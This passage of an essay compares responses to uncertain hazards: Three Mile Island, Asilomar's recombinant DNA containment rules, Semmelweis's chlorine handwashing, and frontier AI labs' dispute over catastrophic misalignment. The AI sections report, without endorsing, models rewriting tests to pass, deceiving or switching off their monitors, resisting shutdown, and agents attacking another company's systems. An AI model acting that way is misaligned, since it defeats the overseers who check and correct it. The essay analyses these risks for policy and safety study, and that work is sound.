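The accident also restored the credibility of WASH-1400, the study that the NRC had just disowned, because the study had stressed the dangers of small leaks and operator errors. The accident had begun with a small leak, and operators' errors had made it worse. The president's commission used the study to argue that Americans should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the 400 reactor-years their plants had already run. It criticised the NRC for not using the study systematically and called for more research into the likelihood and consequences of accidents, especially those involving small leaks and human error.

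Three Mile Island supported the study's account of how accidents happen better than its estimate of how likely they were. If the chance of a meltdown had been one in 17,000 per reactor-year, as the 1974 draft calculated, the chance of a meltdown within 400 reactor-years was only about 2 per cent. Either the industry had been unlucky or the estimate was too low, and a single accident was not enough to tell which.

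Engineers could use probabilistic risk assessment without settling how safe reactors were. By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered it important for licensing, designing new reactors and deciding what to inspect. The NRC's historian believes the method recovered because analysts no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could concentrate on making them safer.

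## What happened when a danger was only conjectured, or a practice had no accepted explanation?

Reactor engineers argued about the odds of a meltdown, but they knew how fuel melts. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists took precautions against diseases that nobody had caught, from organisms that did not yet exist. Doctors at Vienna's main maternity hospital in 1847, by contrast, faced a danger that had been killing almost one woman a day in one of its clinics. A young doctor there found a way to prevent most of the deaths, but he could not explain to his profession's satisfaction why it worked.

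### An experiment nobody ran

In June 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, described a planned experiment to a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She wanted to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, an instructor on the course, knew that *E. coli* grows in the human gut. He feared the experiment might give people cancer, as he recalls in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022). He contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop.

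*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg at first saw no real danger but suspended the work that winter. Mertz later joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube and sterilised the product instead of putting it into bacteria. Berg listened to Pollack even though Pollack had no authority over his laboratory and no evidence of harm. This is a fair sign of a questioning attitude and a willingness to stop work, years before anyone wrote a rule.

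By 1973, other scientists had used an easier method to put antibiotic-resistance genes, and then frog DNA, into *E. coli*. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, including harmful ones, so an inserted gene might spread widely. Berg and colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

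### Containment matched to a guess

In February 1975, 155 people, including 21 journalists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium. They disagreed about the danger. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now heckled, saying that nobody could even measure the risks. The historian Matthew Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Watson and many others thought there was no danger.

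At the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, participants debated the organisers' draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) acknowledged in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that assessments of the risks "may differ", though they thought few people, if any, considered the method free of risk. They proposed matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk, starting cautiously and revising the scale as evidence came in.

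| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting random fragments of mammal DNA into bacteria | Air pressure that keeps germs in, gloves, weakened bacteria |
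| High | Making a highly virulent germ resistant to a useful antibiotic | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria |
| Deferred | Copying toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous germs | None considered good enough yet |

The scale depended on the theories of the day. Mammal DNA ranked above frog DNA because many virologists suspected that warm-blooded animals carried dormant cancer viruses in their genes. Stanley Falkow, who worked on bacterial DNA, felt that virologists had dominated the discussions and that his own field had received the strictest prohibitions.

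Despite this, the participants accepted the principle of containment almost unanimously, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. An airlock holds back a microbe regardless of what disease it might cause, and microbiologists already used airlocks for germs they knew to be deadly. During the meeting, scientists also realised that they could breed bacteria too weak to multiply outside a laboratory, which would provide a second barrier if the first failed.

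The agreement on containment was incompletely theorized, since sceptics could accept containment as a condition of resuming work and worried scientists could accept it as protection. Containment also solved a problem that one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, described in a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*: nobody could discover how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. Containment let scientists take a small risk to find out.

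They also had a self-interested reason to agree. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), one participant recalls that lawyers at the meeting warned them that if they did not take the lead, less sympathetic people would. Cobb thinks the fear of harsher federal regulation decided the matter.

The biologists agreed on a remedy while still disputing whether the hazard existed and how likely it was. The mechanism they proposed for the harm was only a chain of possibilities. They had no evidence that the harm could happen, but they acted because a catastrophe was conceivable and they faced the prospect of regulation.

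### Rules with money behind them

In the summer of 1976, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar proposals into guidelines with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 might survive if it all spilled. This helps explain why the scientists at Asilomar had deferred experiments with more than 10 litres of culture if the product could be harmful. At the strictest biological level, researchers had to confirm the bacteria's weakness by feeding them to animals.

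The guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded, according to NIH (1976). NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its support, according to the National Library of Medicine, so it did not need a new law to enforce them. Congress passed none of the bills proposed in the 1970s to control the research, though some states and localities adopted rules. The field was also small enough for most of its leading members to have met in one room. The rules did not cover private companies, though many complied voluntarily.

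Even university laboratories did not always comply with the NIH guidelines. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to clone the rat insulin gene and used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the resulting bacteria before eventually destroying them. An observer in a neighbouring laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Berg's caution in 1971 had evidently not spread to everyone who later had to follow the guidelines.

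The rules also changed what scientists chose to do. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required the highest level of physical containment. Herbert Boyer, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Genentech, instead arranged for chemists to build an artificial gene, which the rules did not cover. This approach also avoided the unknown fragments of animal DNA that the rules were meant to contain.

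NIH began relaxing the guidelines in December 1978. Scientists had gained experience without seeing the feared harm, and NIH had paid for experiments to test the risks. Biologists had also discovered that the genes of animals and other higher organisms contain introns, stretches that a cell must cut out before it can use the gene. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so an animal gene was less likely to work in them than people had feared. In January 1980, NIH lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 per cent of studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Relaxing the rules was still hard work. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that a spoof telegram, supposedly from the Vatican, celebrated the end of the "long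 struggle" over the 1978 revision.

The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) call the episode a remarkable success in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, although they think the original fears were "greatly overstated". If the fears were overstated, containment may have prevented little, and the lack of a disaster does not show that it worked. A sceptic had already argued in The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* that evolution and epidemiology offered plenty of evidence about the danger. The precautions were still reasonable, because the moratorium lasted about seven months and scientists had designed the containment scale so that they could loosen it.

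Asilomar is a weaker precedent for dangers that turn out to be real. The evidence led to looser rules, which nearly every researcher wanted. Nobody knows whether the same scientists would have tightened the rules, with patents and careers at stake, if an experiment had shown a real danger.

### Who was in the room

The Asilomar organisers kept the agenda narrow. At the opening session, the biologist David Baltimore excluded the genetic engineering of humans and the military uses of the technique. The organisers had також considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not. Few participants knew that Stanford had applied three months earlier for a patent on the basic technique. Berg knew, and worried that publicity would derail the talks about safety. Cobb thinks news of the application would have made the scientists' attempt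 to regulate themselves look like a way to get rich quickly. He adds that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme.

The best defence of the narrow agenda comes from the anniversary meeting in February 2025, where about 300 people discussed subjects ranging from biological weapons to public control of biotechnology. They produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of attendees. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the scientists of 1975 bound themselves to limits that NIH could turn into rules, whereas nobody who signed an entreaty promised to do anything. Cobb is more forgiving and sees the entreaties as beginnings that reflect much harder questions. The comparison is imperfect because by 2025 the techniques had become cheap and widespread, and no single funder could keep the field united.

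The complaint that scientists judged themselves is almost as old as NIH's guidelines. Roy Curtiss, who had been at Asilomar, told a public hearing in 1976 that researchers might seem to have vested interests in the rules, and suggested that NIH consult a wider range of people. NIH had already sought advice at an open meeting from consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, but it published guidelines much like those the scientific experts had recommended. In December 1978, it added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of them non-biologists, though by then it was relaxing the rules.

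Some reassessments at the anniversary were harsher. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually produced "reactive distrust". Shobita Parthasarathy, whose editorial the Ford School of Public Policy summarises in *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), thinks the conference may have made it harder for scientists to consider the global public's concerns. Imperiale told Michigan Public that gathering the experts was right when so few people did the work, but that researchers should no longer be the only ones with a say.

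The objection seems less serious than it sounds when applied to laboratory safety. Adopting strict rules themselves was the scientists' surest way to avoid stricter ones from Congress, so their self-interest pushed them towards caution. The objection is more persuasive on who would own the technology and what people should use it for, where the scientists' interests did not favour restraint.

### Chlorine in Vienna

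The Vienna General Hospital had two free maternity clinics. From 1840, medical students and junior doctors trained in Clinic 1 and midwives in Clinic 2. The hospital assigned women to a clinic according to when they arrived. Childbed fever, an infection after birth, killed so many in Clinic 1 that women tried to avoid it. An official commission in 1846 blamed the deaths on foreigners, bad ventilation and dirty linen, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*.

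Ignaz Semmelweis, the assistant physician in Clinic 1, found a better explanation after a colleague died in March 1847. A student had cut the colleague with a scalpel during an autopsy, and the colleague's body showed much the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. Doctors and students in Clinic 1 performed autopsies and examined women in labour, while the student midwives in Clinic 2 did not attend autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that "cadaverous particles" on the doctors' hands caused the fever, and in mid-May he introduced handwashing with chlorine.

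Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the clinic's deaths from his records.

| Period in Clinic 1 | Conditions | Deaths among women admitted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1840 to October 1846 | No chlorine | 2,117 of 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | No chlorine, few autopsies | 75 of 1,523 | 4.9% |
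| April 1847 | No chlorine, Semmelweis back in post | 57 of 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | Washing begins mid-month | 36 of 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | Chlorine washing | 122 of 6,189 | 2.0% |

Clinic 1 admitted 3,556 women in 1848, and 45 of them died. That death rate, 1.3 per cent, was the same as in the midwives' clinic. At the rate before November 1846, about 400 women would have died.

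Deaths fell in the winter of 1846–47, before anyone was washing with chlorine, so washing cannot explain that fall. The doctor who replaced Semmelweis for those months rarely took part in autopsies, and neither did his students. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis, who performed autopsies regularly, returned. If his theory was right, some of the women died because of what he carried on his hands.

The records have gaps that could distort the comparison. Before the washing began, the hospital sometimes moved sick women from Clinic 1 to other wards, and their deaths there were not included in the clinic's death rate. That makes the earlier rate too low and the real improvement larger. Stang and colleagues consider it unrealistic that such transfers explain the low rate in 1848, because they calculate that the clinic would have had to move out another 360 women who then died.

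### Why the washing did not spread

Most leading obstetricians remained unconvinced by Semmelweis's account. Stang and colleagues suggest five possible reasons, only one of which is the missing mechanism. Doctors at the time attributed childbed fever to bad air or to influences from the atmosphere, the earth and the cosmos. Accepting Semmelweis's account meant giving up both theories without a new theory of disease to replace them. The other possible reasons are that doctors were not yet used to statistical arguments, that Semmelweis did not publish his full account until 1861, that he wrote repetitively, and that he insulted his opponents. His superior in Vienna also opposed him, and the hospital did not extend his appointment in 1849.

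Semmelweis's late publication and his manners only partly explain why many doctors rejected his results. Colleagues reported the results in 1848, and a medical journal notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever* (1852), called his evidence "overwhelming" nine years before his book appeared. Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen in 1795 and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston in 1843 had also suspected that birth attendants carried the disease, yet many doctors still blamed the air in 1847. Neither man had Semmelweis's figures, however, so historians cannot cleanly separate the effect of the missing mechanism from that of weaker evidence.

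The missing mechanism probably mattered so much because doctors already had other explanations for the fever. If it came from the air, washing their hands was pointless. They also had a personal reason to reject the idea that their hands spread it, since that implied they had been killing their patients. The biologists at Asilomar had no established theory to overcome.

A doctor also could not easily see that handwashing worked. Nearly 90 in 100 women survived when doctors did not wash their hands, and about 98 in 100 survived when they did. Lieutenant Parke felt his aircraft leave its spin as soon as he reversed the rudder, but an obstetrician had to rely on counts from hundreds of births to see the benefit of washing.

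In Vienna, everyone agreed that childbed fever existed, and the hospital's records showed how often it killed, but people disputed its mechanism and remedy. Semmelweis relied on his tables in the absence of an accepted mechanism, and he had the authority to impose handwashing in his own clinic. Even there, the death rate rose to more than 4 per cent in the autumn of 1847, which he blamed partly on students who had washed carelessly. He had no authority over obstetricians elsewhere, and no funder could make them wash. Semmelweis died in 1865. Louis Pasteur grew the bacteria from the blood of a woman with childbed fever about 30 years after Semmelweis's discovery.

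## How divided are frontier AI labs over catastrophic misalignment?

No AI system has caused a catastrophe by pursuing aims of its own. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, are therefore in much the same position as the biologists at Asilomar, who took precautions against a harm nobody had seen.

Developers train a modern AI model rather than programming its behaviour line by line. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model towards whatever behaviour scores well. Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and rewards it whenever the repaired program passes a set of tests. The model may learn to repair software, or it may learn to get the tests passed by any means, including rewriting them. Nobody can tell which it has learned until a case comes up in which the two aims lead to different behaviour. Misalignment is this gap between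 the aims developers intended and the aims a model acts on. It is catastrophic if the resulting harm is very large and possibly irreversible.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), considers generalisation the fundamental difficulty. Models increasingly work in situations unlike those in their training, and developers cannot be sure which of the values they taught will carry over. Rewarding good conduct in training may not produce it in situations the training did not cover. A model trained on examples of good character and then pushed hard towards difficult goals can learn to bend its decent-sounding reasoning to suit those goals.

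A misaligned model also needs the means to do great damage. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), it would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

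Many people call this danger "loss of control" instead of misalignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a definition in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It adds that people could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted enough of what they depend on. The terms overlap, but a lab that lists one as a danger does not necessarily accept every claim about the other.

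### What the labs have put in writing

Anthropic has published the most explicit ratings. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) estimated a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) analysed sabotage by the company's own models before any other danger. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

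These ratings cover models that Anthropic had already built. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, reviewed the 2025 report internally. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. A person can consistently think that today's model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that its successors quite possibly will.

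OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in an essay on the company's website that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The essay is signed, so it is better evidence of what he believes than of company policy.

The *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) from xAI, now SpaceXAI, named malicious use and loss of control as the two major categories of risk. The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) lists loss of control beside risks such as cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It follows a European Union code of practice that names the same risks, so the list may show only compliance, which was also poor evidence of conviction at Three Mile Island.

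Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025 to cover the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control.

### Agreement between rivals

In August 2026 the two leading labs disagreed in public. OpenAI paused some model work after finding that a forthcoming model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were solid enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

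*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leaders responded within nine hours on 12 September. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was among those who questioned the proposal, according to *保安全还是保速度？* by the Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026). But people can doubt a slowdown without denying the danger, and 吕 thinks the quarrel was never about whether AI carries risk.

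The four leaders agreed on slowing down in the abstract, but Berkowitz pointed out that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. Amodei's version allows training to continue. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace, but in the same essay he explained that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

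### Staff and their managers

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were caught in a race to get there first. This is one departing researcher's impression, and Pachocki's essay, published two days earlier, is evidence against his view of OpenAI's staff.

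*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers who clash with company strategy and are too scarce for executives to ignore. OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised, and employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Their influence had limits, since OpenAI also fired three employees that week for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The article is good evidence that staff have influence, but most of the disputes it covers concern politics and government contracts, so it is only weak evidence that staff and managers interpret the safety data differently.

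The November report, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), bears more directly on misalignment. It drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

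Two dozen sources are enough to show that this argument is happening, but not how many of the companies' employees take each side. Spokespeople for OpenAI and Anthropic did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI's said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", a fair objection to a plan that only withholds models from the public.

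Published estimates of AI risk don't show a gap between managers and engineers like the one at NASA, where managers put the odds of losing a shuttle a thousand times lower than working engineers did.

| Person | Estimate | Harm in question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | 10% to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
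| Elon Musk, chief executive, SpaceX | Around 20% | "Doom", loosely defined |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% to 20% | "Doom", loosely defined |
| Roman Yampolskiy, safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", loosely defined |

Amodei's figure covers more outcomes than Hubinger's, so the two cannot be compared exactly. But Amodei, a chief executive, puts the chance of civilisational catastrophe at one in ten or more, whereas NASA's managers offered reassuringly tiny numbers. Hubinger has also endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. The two sides seem to disagree about whether the company should keep building before the problem is solved. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to do so.

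### What researchers say when asked

The best-known survey, now dated, was run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts. It covered 2,778 AI researchers and asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to human extinction, or to an equally lasting and drastic loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. Individual answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent. A mean more than three times the median implies that a minority gave very high figures.

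Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About 20,000 researchers were invited, and roughly one in seven replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to a different criticism, that only a handful of respondents answered questions about extinction. Nearly all of them did, but the wording may still have influenced their answers, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

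Answers clearly depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience almost the same question, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent.

Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let researchers describe their worries in their own words. Only 3 per cent were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and the subject was not among the top ten concerns. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

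A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports on a panel of 272 international experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. If business continued as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. If people took pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and misalignment was not named among them. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

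The panel's bar for a catastrophe was low compared with extinction. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion would qualify, and Amodei's botnet could cause a loss that large without killing anyone. The experts also answered before the 2026 incidents that changed Amodei's mind.

In November 2026 researchers asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10 per cent, with nine in ten estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Their agreement is weak evidence, because developers train models on much the same writing, so the models are nothing like a panel of independent experts.

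### The case for doubt

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who spent many years at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs, has long argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He says evolution gave humans that drive and engineers need not build it into machines. He expects engineers to give AI systems objectives and guardrails and to improve these with experience, as they made jet engines reliable by building and refining them. He also cites a false alarm from 2019, when OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, withheld the full version of a model called GPT-2 because people might misuse it. The model was weak by later standards. LeCun said he had laughed at the decision then and that people should laugh at the same warnings now.

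Amodei partly concedes the point about timing. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying that year's models to understand dangerous ones was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. But he argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. The reply to LeCun's main argument is that engineers design a jet engine part by part, whereas AI, in Pachocki's phrase, is "grown more than designed". A developer who cannot write the objective directly into the machine has to train it in and then find out whether the machine learned it.

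The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They argue that a company will not give an AI system control of anything important until it has proved reliable on smaller jobs, and that a system that interpreted its instructions in a dangerously literal way would fail those jobs first. They also argue that ordinary methods, such as limiting a system's access, monitoring it and building in fail-safes, can keep it under control even if nobody has solved alignment. They regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They do not think anyone can estimate its probability well enough to guide policy, so they prefer measures that make society more resilient whichever danger turns out to be real. They think concentrating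 AI in a few trusted companies would make society more fragile.

The labs' own conduct is some evidence against this argument. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, told reporters that labs had run models internally before putting safeguards in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Companies evidently sometimes give a system power before establishing that they can trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the problem was careless security, which better security would fix.

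It is harder to know whether good behaviour on small jobs predicts good behaviour on large ones. It normally does with ordinary machines, which do not detect when someone is testing them. A researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, they will be able to trick people, in which case a clean record could be part of the trick. Pachocki writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise. Without one, neither he nor the sceptics can say how well a clean record on small jobs predicts behaviour on large ones.

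Sceptics have a stronger case against the probability estimates. Hinton conceded to CNN that anybody who gives them is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun agrees that every estimate is wild, though he thinks an AI catastrophe is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Other critics accept the danger but distrust the people who describe it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was a bid to write rules that suited them. Amodei's motives matter more to his argument about who should set the pace than to his argument for the danger, which does not depend on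 them because a self-interested warning can still be true.

### Outsiders who think the labs too confident

Some outside researchers instead criticise the labs' safety arguments as too weak. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reactor operators drew similar reassurance from their record before Three Mile Island, though METR stated how much its conclusion depended on the model's record.

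METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is blunter on a second question, whether Anthropic's models could cause catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its risk rating of "very low", though METR had not shown that the rating was wrong.

The boundary between insiders and outsiders is blurred. In a September 2026 paper, lead author Chan and co-authors including Hinton, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned that AI could soon accelerate its own development.

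### Four parts, unevenly disputed

| Part | Leaders of the four labs that backed a slowdown | Alarmed staff | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Accepted | Accepted | Speculative, or very unlikely |
| Mechanism | Values that fail to carry over to new situations, made worse as AI builds AI | The same, with models that learn to deceive their monitors | People would first have to hand over power carelessly |
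| Likelihood | 10% to 25% for Amodei, who thinks good choices can make it very small | Over 10% within a decade for Hubinger | No estimate worth using |
| Remedy | Slow down while safety research catches up | From better safeguards to an end to training | Ordinary engineering, security and resilience |

The labs' leaders and their most alarmed employees now both say that a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. Sceptics outside the labs mostly argue that the risk is remote or manageable rather than nonexistent. Even LeCun's comparison with nuclear war leaves far more room for precautions than General Electric's estimate of one chance in 400 trillion that a shutdown would fail. People in aviation agreed that crashes were a hazard because they had seen the wreckage, but agreement about AI rests on argument and on much smaller incidents. It could weaken if several years passed without anything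 worse.

People agree only in outline about the mechanism of catastrophic misalignment. They can describe how a model might come to act on the wrong aims, but they cannot predict which models will. They agree even less about the odds. Amodei thinks the usual question about the odds is badly framed, because it assumes a fixed chance of disaster when the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. On his view, people cannot settle how likely disaster is until they settle how to prevent it.

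The labs are most divided over the remedy. Some of the people Mills describes want safer ways to train the next model, while some of their colleagues do not want anyone to train it. This division matters more than the one at Diablo Canyon, where staff disagreed about how to run the plant but all meant to keep it running.

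## What safety practices have the labs adopted without settling that dispute?

Frontier labs have relied mostly on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a stated warning sign appears. For example, a lab might promise to tighten security if a model becomes able to help someone build a biological weapon. A lab collects these promises in a published policy called a frontier safety framework. Someone who expects the warning sign next year and someone who thinks it will never appear can both accept such a promise.

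### One per cent and 50 per cent

Suppose Ann and Ben run an AI company. Ann puts the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe at 1 per cent, and Ben puts it at 50 per cent. Ben wants to stop training new models for six months while researchers improve the safeguards. His plan would cost $2 billion, and Ann refuses to spend that much on a danger she considers remote.

They then find that they agree about a warning sign, because both believe a model would secretly switch off the software that monitors it before any catastrophe. If a company saw this and carried on, both would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent. They disagree only about whether a model will ever switch off its monitoring.

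| | Ann | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the warning sign appears | 2% | 100% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it appears and the company carries on | 50% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 1% | 50% |
| Average cost of promising to pause if it appears | $40 million | $2 billion |

The company promises to pause if a model switches off its monitor. Ann, who thinks the danger is remote, accepts because she doubts the company will ever have to pause, and because she would change her mind if a model did this. Ben accepts because the pause would come before the catastrophe he fears. Even General Electric, which was confident in its reactor shutdowns, could have promised to add a backup if one ever failed, since it would not have expected to need one.

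Their agreement depends on the second row of the table. Ann could also have reached 1 per cent by being as sure as Ben that the warning sign would appear, but thinking it would mean only a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, because models often break things by accident. She would then expect to spend the full $2 billion on a danger she still considered remote, and would probably refuse. An if-then commitment helps people who disagree about whether a warning will come, but only if they agree on what it would mean.

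Even a promise they both accept can break down when it has to be kept. Suppose a model deletes a file that the monitor needs. Ben says this is the warning sign, while Ann says the model was clearing disk space. She now has a strong reason to read the promise narrowly, because a 2 per cent chance of losing $2 billion has become a near certainty. They may also argue about who pays, since the safety staff want the pause but the shareholders would bear most of its cost. And if a rival trains a similar model during the six-month pause, the company loses customers and the world is no safer.

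### From proposal to policy

The idea of agreeing on AI policy without agreeing on the danger is older than the labs' frameworks. In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an incompletely theorized agreement between scholars who worried about AI's near-term effects and those who worried about its long-term ones. Both groups would keep their own reasons but work together on selected policies that served both their aims. This is easier for scholars than for labs, which can lose sales by supporting such a policy.

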